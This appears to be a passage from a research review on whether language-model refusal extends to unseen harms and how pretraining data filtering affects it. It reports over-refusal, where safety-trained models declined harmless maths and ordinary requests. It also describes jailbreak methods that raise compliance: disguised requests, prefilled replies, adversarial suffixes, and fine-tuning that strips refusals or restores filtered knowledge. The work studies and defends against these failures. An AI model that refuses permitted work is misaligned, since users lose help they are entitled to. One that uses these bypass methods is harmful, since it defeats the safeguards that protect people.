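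A model can therefore have both a shared signal for harm and separate signals for particular kinds of harm. Refusal tied to the shared signal could extend to a category missing from the training examples, but for hate speech it would leave some of the available evidence unused. The signals are not fully separate, because most residuals also strengthened the shared signal in the model's later layers.

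The same experiment measured harmfulness judgements and refusals separately. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. A model may therefore represent a new request as harmful and still answer it. Park and colleagues used only harmful prompts that each model already refused, so their results do not show what happens inside a model when refusal fails to extend to a category.

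### Familiar harms in unfamiliar words

Refusal training generalises less well to harmful requests that users disguise. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked whether a model that complies with a disguised request lacks the knowledge to recognise the harm or fails to use knowledge it has.

Researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The trained model complied with 3.5% of new harmful requests when they were stated plainly, but with 45.5% to 92% when they were disguised in one of four ways.

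More examples of the same type did not reliably help. A version trained on 800 harmful requests resisted three of the four disguises better than the version trained on 5,000. The comparison is imperfect because the larger training set also had about twice as many ordinary requests per harmful one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model knew enough to refuse but did not use that knowledge consistently. They offer three pieces of evidence. In one test, they sampled 64 answers to each request and kept the safest, and the attack success rate fell to between 5% and 32%, depending on the disguise.

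This test is weaker than it looks, because a model that refused 3% of all requests at random would refuse at least once in 64 attempts about 86% of the time, without recognising anything. Sampling can also turn refusals into answers. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses, with high randomness, to each prompt that models normally refused. Between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Applying the 64-answer test to harmless requests in the same disguises would show whether the extra refusals depended on the requests being harmful.

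Their second piece of evidence comes from the model's activations. They interpret it with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one distribution performs on another:

error on disguised requests ≤ error on plain requests + distance between the two kinds + λ

The distance is measured in the model's internal representations, and λ is the error that would remain even if the representations matched. The refusal-trained model's representations clearly separated plain harmful requests from helpful ones, but mixed disguised harmful requests with the helpful ones. Wang and colleagues infer that training on short refusals taught the model to rely on superficial cues, which the disguises removed.

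The strongest evidence comes from changing the training answers while keeping the same harmful requests. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote step-by-step reasoning for each request, following guidelines that told it to check its reasoning for safety. The team kept the answers that followed the guidelines and ended in refusal, then trained the smaller model on them without showing it the guidelines. Average compliance with the four kinds of disguised request fell from about 61% to 16%, but remained at 44% for the hardest kind.

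The model improved without training on examples of the disguises, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned about harm more widely. But some of that knowledge may have come from GPT-4o, because a page of reasoning contains far more information about harm than "I'm sorry" does. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) takes a related approach but derives its guideline from contrasting cases rather than relying on human-written rules.

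Changing a model's internal representations during training can also extend refusal. Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with two methods that do this. Starting from the same version of Llama 3, those two methods reduced compliance with the hardest kind of disguised request to between 2% and 4%, compared with 26% for the reasoning method.

### How specific harms could lead to a general refusal

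Researchers have traced part of the process behind refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. No word in the request is harmful by itself, so the refusal depends on a fact about chemistry that the model probably learned in pretraining.

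The researchers divided the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts. Some features respond to specific dangers, such as hidden back doors in software, and are active mostly on documents like those used in pretraining. These feed into more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in conversations between a user and an assistant. The general features then lead the model to refuse.

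When the researchers looked for features using only pretraining data, they found very few connected with refusal. They therefore suggest that a model learns many separate concepts of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to general features for harmful requests. The model could then refuse a harm that had no safety examples by using a concept it had already learned in pretraining. The researchers did not test this by leaving a category out of training, but it would help explain why refusal extends to new languages and perhaps to new categories.

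It also suggests why disguising a harmful request works. In one case, the model did not connect the dangerous subject with the request for instructions until it had started to answer, so the general features stayed mostly inactive when they should have caused a refusal.

A separate mechanism can make the same model decline because it lacks knowledge. When asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it replies that it can't find a record of such a person. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with a user, and familiar names suppress them. The name "Michael Jordan" suppresses them, so the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names during the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

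This default could stop a model from giving instructions for misusing a drug it has never encountered. But the model would decline a harmless question about the drug for the same reason, so this would not be a refusal in the sense used here. The default is also unreliable. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had apparently weakened the default even though the model did not know the answer.

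### When refusal reaches too far

A refused request has no label showing which part was harmful. A model trained to refuse help with a fake testimonial video might learn to avoid deception or to avoid making videos. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts that become associated with refusal.

The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harm from 248 training requests while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about opening one legally. They then tested a version of Llama 3 8B whose earlier refusal training had been largely undone.

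Before the new safety training, this model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them. When the team added general harmless examples and gave the refusals 20% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. With looser paraphrases, which dropped some of the original details, these figures fell to 96% and 45%. Refusal therefore spread most to requests that closely resembled the harmful examples, whether or not they were harmful.

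The remedy was to train the model to answer harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones. The table compares 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general ones. The first three rows show refusals of harmless requests, and the last row shows compliance with harmful ones.

| Test | Before safety training | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
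| Ordinary chatbot requests, refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests, answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The model trained with general examples rejected nearly every harmful request, but it also rejected almost all the mathematics problems. Its low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that it had learned to recognize harm. Training with the matched examples made it far better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also answered more of the harmful ones.

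Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals of harmless requests below their original level, but their figures for this model are above that level on all five tests. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify answers that decline only part of a request. Such errors can't explain a gap as large as the one between 96% and 1% on mathematics.

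Matched harmless requests serve the same purpose here as difficult outliers did for the classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues, but they lie on the other side of the boundary. The effect weakened when Xue and colleagues used looser paraphrases as the harmless training examples. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55–60%, while compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to about 4%.

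### What the model had already read

In these experiments, researchers either left some languages or disguises out of safety training or compared categories of harm after training. None removed the harm from pretraining, so when a model refuses a harm missing from its safety examples, it may be connecting refusal to something it already represents as harmful.

This still matters to a developer who can't write an example for every harm, but it is weak evidence that a model could refuse a harm it had read nothing about.

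Pretraining may even supply examples of refusal. Base models, which have had no post-training, sometimes refuse harmful requests. One commenter in the online discussion *base llms refuse too* finds this unsurprising, because assistants commonly refuse harmful instructions and a base model predicts what an assistant would write. Another suggests that the same model would show fewer scruples when predicting what a "henchman" would write. The refusals may also arise because developers now pretrain on more than ordinary web pages. The corpus for Qwen2, for example, included instruction data and text generated by an earlier Qwen model.

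The results for Apertus v1.5 in *How I Aligned Your Model* are consistent with this. Its base version complied with only 2.3% of the harmful requests in languages other than English and refused 34% of their harmless counterparts. These figures are approximate because the team could not score 10% to 35% of the replies. Orgad and colleagues likewise saw some refusals from pretrained Qwen models and suspected that the developers had already given these models some safety training.

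Bai and colleagues' preference models were also pretrained, yet those trained only on helpfulness favoured harmful replies. Later training that rewards only compliance may therefore remove a tendency to refuse that comes from pretraining. Safety examples could help partly by preserving and strengthening that tendency.

### Harms newer than the training data

A harm that first appears after a model's knowledge cutoff would be a stricter test. Suppose dealers start calling a new drug "glimmer" a month after the cutoff. If someone asks how to slip glimmer into a stranger's drink unnoticed, the model can recognise the harm from the rest of the sentence, and refusal training could extend to the request through what the model knows about poisoning. But if someone asks where to buy glimmer in bulk, nothing in the question distinguishes the drug from make-up, and refusal training can't teach the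 model that glimmer is a drug if the name didn't exist yet.

None of the experiments above used slang or products that appeared after the cutoff. The closest evidence comes from *How I Aligned Your Model*, which replaced general terms in harmful requests with the names of groups, events and institutions from particular cultures, some of which a model might know poorly. If obscurity alone defeated refusal, these requests should have succeeded more often than the general versions. They succeeded less often with most of the leading models, but more often with Apertus 8B and one Olmo model.

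When the team kept the wording the same and changed only the names, local and general terms got the models to comply about equally often, but on different requests. Both versions worked on fewer than half of the harmful tasks where at least one did. A developer who tested only general terms would therefore have missed some failures.

Local names are an imperfect substitute for new ones. The team drew them from lists generated by a language model, so at least one model had learned the names, and others may have too. A better test would use terms coined after the cutoff, check that the model can't define them, and pair each harmful term with an equally new harmless one. Without the harmless terms, a model that declined every question containing an unknown word would appear to recognise new harms perfectly.

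Such tests would soon go out of date, because the new terms would enter the next model's pretraining corpus. Developers can create a more lasting gap in a model's knowledge by filtering harmful text out of that corpus. They can also then compare the filtered model with one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

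## What happens to refusal when toxic and harmful text is removed from pretraining?

Developers commonly filter abusive and pornographic text out of pretraining corpora. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automatic filters for explicit material and personal data, and says that later filters will target individual harms. A model learns to imitate its training text, so one trained on less abuse should produce less of it, but it also has fewer examples from which to learn to recognize abuse. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas, as recounted in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

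Identifying abuse and refusing to help with it are different abilities, so this finding alone doesn't show whether filtering weakens refusal. Two teams have since trained models from scratch on corpora with different amounts of harmful text, then compared how the models behaved after further training.

### Sorting web pages by safety

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked with models of 1.7 billion parameters. Their corpus combined code, mathematics and synthetic text with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Even their "raw" data was therefore milder than the open web. They gave each page a safety score:

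| Score | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe |
| 1 | Mild swearing, or a casual mention of a stressful subject |
| 2 | Minor insults, or casual financial or medical advice |
| 3 | Stereotypes, or brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs or detailed references to illegal activity |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats or instructions for illegal acts |

Two classifiers scored every page, and the team kept the higher score. This caught more of the unsafe text but also marked some harmless pages as unsafe.

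A corpus limited to pages that score 0 therefore lacks far more than instructions for crime and passages that promote harm. It also lacks many passages that condemn harm. A news report about a man jailed for poisoning his wife would probably score 3 because it briefly mentions a crime, even though it treats the poisoning as wrong.

### Putting the harmful text back in another form

Maini and colleagues also tried four ways of keeping the unsafe material while changing how the model met it.

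**Rewriting with context.** The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, classroom scripts and similar formats. The prompt required it to keep the main ideas, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. One original page contained little more than website menus and a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism.

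The team turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", which made the dialogues more varied.

**Moral education.** The same language model turned these dialogues into articles in the style of educational websites that explain the principle behind a refusal.

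**Harmfulness tags.** The team inserted a special marker, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. The markers amounted to 5% of the length of each unsafe passage. Because a language model learns to predict what comes next, it learns to expect the marker in harmful passages, and so to estimate whether the text so far is unsafe.

### Choosing words with the help of the tags

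A method called Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several possible continuations at once, extends each by one token (a word or piece of a word), and keeps the most probable results. The safe version adds a check:

1. Extend each continuation with its most probable next tokens.
2. For each result, calculate the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
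3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the most probable continuations and repeat.

Suppose the model is completing "My neighbour's dog barks all night, so I will" and keeps two continuations at a time.

| Next word | Probability | Chance that the tag follows |
|---|---|---|
| threaten | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ask | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| poison | 0.15 | 0.70 |
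| move | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Ordinary beam search would keep "threaten" and "ask". Safe Beam Search discards "threaten" and "poison", then keeps "ask" and "move". Since it always discards half of the continuations, it has no fixed standard of safety. If all four were harmful, it would keep the two that seemed least harmful.

The method also depends on harmful text. A model that had never read any would have nothing with which to associate the tag.

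### Compliance after a mathematics lesson

Maini and colleagues added the four interventions one at a time and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8% |

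The model trained on the safest text complied most often, but the team ran the test in the table after two more stages of training had followed pretraining. Every model first went through the same kind of instruction tuning, which taught it to follow users' requests and included two collections of safety examples. The team then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K does not cover safety, but earlier research had found that harmless training of this kind can weaken refusal.

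The table therefore measures how well refusal survives later training. Maini and colleagues report that every model had an attack success rate near zero before the mathematics training. They also write that the rate for standard models nearly quadrupled during that training, which implies that it started at about 10%. With either starting rate, a developer who tested the models right after safety training would have had much less reason to prefer one corpus over another.

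The abstract of the version Maini and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference gives the same overall reduction, from 38.8% to 8.4%. It doesn't mention the mathematics training, so a reader could easily mistake 38.8% for the failure rate of an ordinary safety-trained model.

The safety examples also limit what the experiment can show about ignorance, because the filtered model saw many harmful requests with suitable replies after reading little about harm in pretraining. In the experiments on unseen languages, by contrast, models had read plenty about the harms but lacked safety examples in some of the languages. Maini and colleagues did not test a model that lacked both the reading about harm and the safety examples.

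The team also tested the models straight after pretraining, before training them on any of those safety examples. They gave each base model the opening of a harmful text and checked whether it wrote the rest. The standard model did so 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. But the safety-pretrained model had practised refusal during pretraining, so the difference doesn't come only from what it had learned about harm.

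### How much did each intervention contribute?

Compared with the model trained only on the safest pages, rewriting reduced the attack success rate by 10.2 percentage points. Refusal dialogues reduced it by a further 8.5 points, moral education by 5.1 and tags by about 12. Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but it brought the smallest of the four. The order in which the methods were added may matter, because the moral education articles are derived from the refusal dialogues and might help more in a model that has not already been trained on those dialogues.

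When the team used the tags only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after training on mathematics was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they also used the tags in pretraining. Associations that a model learns throughout pretraining apparently survive later training better than ones it learns at the end.

These gains came with little measurable loss in other abilities. Average scores on nine standard benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. Safety pretraining did not appear to increase refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest effect.

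### Did the filtered model fail because it was ignorant of harm?

Maini and colleagues think the filtered model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. The difference between 43.8% and 38.8% fits this explanation, but it could have other causes.

One possible explanation is that the strict filter made the training data less varied. It removed pages on crime, war, medicine and money, and a model trained without them might understand all kinds of requests less well. The benchmark scores are evidence against this, since the filtered model averaged 42.7% and the raw-data model 42.8%. But those tests mostly cover science, common sense and mathematics, so they might miss a poorer understanding of how people hurt or deceive one another.

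The gap of five percentage points could also be due to chance. It is not large for a comparison between individual models, and two models trained on the same corpus from different random starting points can behave differently. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary.

The effect of rewriting is larger, but the quality of the new text confounds it. A capable language model wrote that text, and clear, well-organised prose may be better training material whatever its subject. The team could have checked this by rewriting harmless pages in the same styles and adding those instead.

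Refusal dialogues are the weakest evidence about knowledge of harm, because they teach refusal directly. A model that practises refusing throughout pretraining gets far more safety training than one that is trained on refusals only at the end. The comparison most relevant to filtering is therefore between 43.8% and 33.6%, where the team added an account of harmful subjects but no refusal dialogues.

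### Does it matter when the model reads about harm?

Five of the same researchers varied the timing in a later paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and other interventions at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Until the interventions began, the models were trained only on safe text.

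With ordinary text generation, the base model that never received the interventions was the least safe, and the safest base models began receiving them after 20% or 60% of training. After instruction tuning and the mathematics problems, starting about 20% of the way through training worked best. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

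Keeping dangerous subjects out of early training therefore seems to do little harm if the model learns about them later. This is useful to a developer who wants to filter only part of a training run. However, the experiment compared training on safe text alone with training on safe text plus explanations and refusals. It had no model trained on the original harmful pages, so it does not confirm the earlier result for raw data.

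Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that started earlier were also trained on more synthetic safety text. They point out that the models with the most of this text were not always the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the pattern. But the model with the least had no refusal dialogues in pretraining, which could explain its poor result regardless of what it knew about harm.

Sam and colleagues also tried to separate safe from harmful web text using probes, which are simple classifiers that test what a model's internal activations encode. The probes did better the earlier the interventions began, especially when the corpus included tags. But in ordinary text generation, models whose interventions began later usually behaved more safely. A model can evidently represent harm more clearly without refusing more often, as Park and colleagues also found when they added signals of harm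 to a model's activations.

The safe-only model may have learned fewer facts. It answered 6.0% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, while the model with interventions from the start answered 12.7%. Maini and colleagues found a corresponding gap of only 0.6 percentage points between raw and filtered data, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from filtering.

### Why rare concepts may be harder to control

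Li and colleagues instead added abusive text to a clean corpus. They suspected that a model trained on little toxic text would represent toxicity poorly, making it hard to suppress without damaging other abilities.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more concepts than it has activations in any one layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as follows:

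entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

v_i and v_j are unit vectors in the directions of the two concepts. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement is 0 when a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another.

Suppose a model has only two activations and must represent three concepts. If it spaces their lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If it places them at 0, 20 and 100 degrees, the first two have an entanglement of 0.94 and the last has an entanglement of 0.17. An engineer could then change the last concept with little effect on the others, but changing either of the first two would also change the other.

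To test whether rare concepts become more entangled, the team trained tiny networks on sequences from three artificial sources. The networks had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, where no arrangement can bring every feature's entanglement below 0.43. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features from a source with little data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the team added more data from that source.

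Toxicity could be a rare feature of this kind in a model trained on filtered text. Its direction might then lie close to that of a harmless concept, such as informal speech or discussion of minority groups, so suppressing toxicity would also suppress that concept.

### What 4chan added

In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered web collection, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models for each mixture.

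As the share of toxic text rose, the models became steadily better at identifying toxicity. A moderate amount also slightly improved their scores on a general knowledge test. The team then used 8,960 statements that people had labelled toxic or harmless to fit probes to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. On average, probes for the model trained on 25% toxic text were more accurate than those for the clean model, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points.

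The average difference is small, but the toxic model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. These heads matter most for steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while it generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths.

They compared steering with three alternatives: a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. An automated rater scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen, which concerns demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts ("RTP" in the table), which contains unfinished sentences likely to lead to toxic endings.

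| Treatment | Clean data: ToxiGen | RTP | Loss | 10% toxic data: ToxiGen | RTP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
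| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so it shows how much each treatment damages general ability. A loss of 2.60 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 3.23 to guessing among about 25.

Without any treatment, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment in the table, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share of 4chan text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

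### Comparing treatments at the same cost

At the same strength, strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and by 0.28 in the clean model, so part of the 10% model's advantage in that row comes from a more damaging intervention.

A fairer comparison uses rows with similar losses. On ToxiGen, the 10% model still did much better. It scored 16.3 under weak steering, with a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 28.3 under medium steering, with a loss of 2.72. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappeared. The 10% model scored 14.3 under medium steering, with a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 under strong steering, with a loss of 2.88.

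These results only partly support the entanglement theory. Weak steering increased the loss by 0.03 in both models, but cut the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 10% model and by only 5 in the clean one. The theory predicts this if the 10% model's direction for toxicity overlaps less with other directions. But the theory also suggests that less overlap should mean fewer side effects, and strong steering caused more of them in the 10% model. The evidence that toxicity was less entangled in Olmo-1B is also indirect, because accurate probes show that a concept is easy to detect, but its direction can still overlap with others.

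With supervised fine-tuning, adding toxic data to pretraining lowered toxicity by only about two points, even at the best share for each collection. The reduction was much larger with DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score after DPO fell from 29.7 with clean data to 13.0 with 10% toxic data, while the loss rose by only 0.02. This result is more relevant to developers than the steering results because DPO is a standard post-training method and changes the model permanently. The best share also depended on the test, since both DPO and fine-tuning gave their lowest ToxiGen scores at 15%.

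### Extra text or toxic text?

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of clean text, so the training corpus grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. Keeping the amount of clean text fixed avoids the loss of clean data that complicates some filtering experiments, but the extra tokens, or their conversational style, could have caused the improvement.

Two results make extra training alone an unlikely explanation. The untreated 10% model predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean one, so the added tokens had not made it a better language model in general. Steering also did not keep improving beyond 10%, which it should have done if more tokens were the cause.

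Style is harder to rule out. 4chan posts are informal arguments, unlike the web pages in C4, and a model that had read more informal speech might separate rudeness from slang more easily. Adding the same number of posts from a polite forum would help distinguish the effect of toxicity from that of style.

Toxicity scores also don't measure refusal. A model can politely explain how to forge a prescription and still get a low score. Li and colleagues came closer to testing refusal by running an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. The attack searches for text to add to each request until the model complies. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

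That last difference is 15 requests out of 200, which might be due to chance. The steered 10% model was also more damaged, and a model that writes less coherently may give less usable help with any request. There is therefore good evidence that toxic pretraining helps control offensive language in these models, but only slight evidence that it helps them refuse harmful requests.

### Where suppression works

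Reducing the influence of harmful text can also make a model much less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much individual tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output, then suppresses their effect during training. This reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with ordinary models, and up to threefold compared with alignment methods such as DPO.

This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose untreated clean model was also less toxic than the others. *IF-GUIDE* changes what the model learns from harmful tokens instead of deleting every document that contains them. Harmfulness tags also keep the text but change its effect on the model.

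*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for text about AI systems. Models trained on text in which AIs reason through high-stakes decisions and choose well developed better tendencies than models trained without text about such situations. This supports including good examples of how to handle a difficult situation, but it is less direct evidence for including bad ones, since a corpus can describe a temptation without describing anyone giving in to it.

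### When rewriting preserves the danger

A separate group, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), tested filtering and rewriting in an artificial world where they could define harm exactly. In *Beyond Safe Data*, they invented a set of drugs and the effects of each. They counted a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because a patient might need the warning. They counted the reverse statement, that heart failure can be caused by drug B, as harmful because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure.

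They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world, then taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused direct requests. The researchers then tried two attacks. In one, they wrote the first word or marker of the model's reply and let the model continue. In the other, they trained the model further on harmless data, much as Maini and colleagues had done with mathematics.

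| Treatment of harmful statements | Success when the attacker starts the reply | Success after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, along with all mention of dangerous effects | near zero | near zero |

Models that had never read a harmful statement could still produce one, because they had read the corresponding warning and could reverse it. Also removing the warnings prevented this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%.

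Rewriting did worse than removal here but better in *Safety Pretraining*, probably because the texts were harmful for different reasons. In the artificial world, the text was harmful because of the facts it contained, and a warning that drug B causes heart failure contains the same fact as an instruction to use it. Much of the web text that Maini and colleagues rewrote was harmful because of its attitude, as with a lynching postcard presented as a curiosity. Adding context can change the attitude a model learns, and so how likely it is to help, but it leaves the facts available to anyone who gets past the refusal.

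*Beyond Safe Data* also tested a method similar to harmfulness tags on real web text. A classifier labelled each short passage "safe" or "unsafe", and the team inserted the label right after it. Models of 1.7 billion parameters trained with these labels in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for models trained with them only in post-training. They also resisted attacks better than Maini and colleagues' finished model.

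The team repeated the comparison with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Verdicts in pretraining still helped at that size, but models that saw them only in post-training improved quickly with size. Larger models may therefore need less exposure to labelled harm in pretraining to learn the distinction later. If so, results from models with one or two billion parameters could exaggerate what a much larger chatbot would lose through filtering.

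The effect of filtering on refusal may also depend on what a developer removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that refusing questions about a technical subject removed from the training data is easier than recognising toxicity. Technical vocabulary can show that a question belongs to the removed subject, whereas an insult may consist entirely of words the model has seen in harmless sentences.

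## Can a model be kept ignorant of a dangerous subject and still refuse questions about it?

A developer who fears biological weapons wants to keep particular facts out of a model and have it refuse requests for them. Removing facts is a different task from cleaning up a model's language. One large experiment shows that filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of such facts, but it did not test refusal. A smaller experiment did, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

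### Removing the biology of weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A short training run is often enough to remove such a model's refusals. The team reasoned that the model would still be of little use to an attacker if it had never learned the relevant facts.

They worked with a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, the virology and laboratory technique covered by a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. Their filter has two stages:

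1. **A word list.** A language model read about 15,000 papers on these subjects and picked out 6,178 scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text, such as "inactivated vaccine". Documents with at least two of these terms go on to the next stage, and the rest stay in the corpus.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examines each flagged document and decides whether to remove it.

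On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The classifier can identify many of the wrongly flagged documents so that they stay in the training data. Running it added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science. The "strong filter" used only the word list and removed every flagged document, about 35 million in all, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak filter" treated the web pages the same way and used the classifier only in the last phase. Most of the filtering for both models was therefore cruder than the two-stage design, and it must have removed a lot of harmless biology.

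Each test question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Because some questions are easy to guess, the team set aside 405 that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
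| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the remaining questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The team also ran a harder version of the test that never shows the model the options side by side. The unfiltered model scored 36%, and the filtered models scored close to chance.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The model with the weak filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and it did slightly better on three tests of language and common sense. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work, mentions a slight drop on MMLU with the strong filter in its shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*.

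### Trying to put the knowledge back

To imitate an attacker, the team trained the finished models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subject for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method retrains a finished model so that harmful subjects scramble its activations. It worked about as well as filtering in the ordinary tests, but a little training on the papers restored the model's knowledge to its original level. Even training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained nothing from the same training. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has.

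The attack used about 0.05% as much text as each model's pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They suggest that good training data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI therefore describes the models as resistant to tampering but does not expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data.

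### Filtering by commercial developers

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, and that the critical difficulty is labelling it accurately at scale. Few of these developers publish measurements of the effect of filtering.

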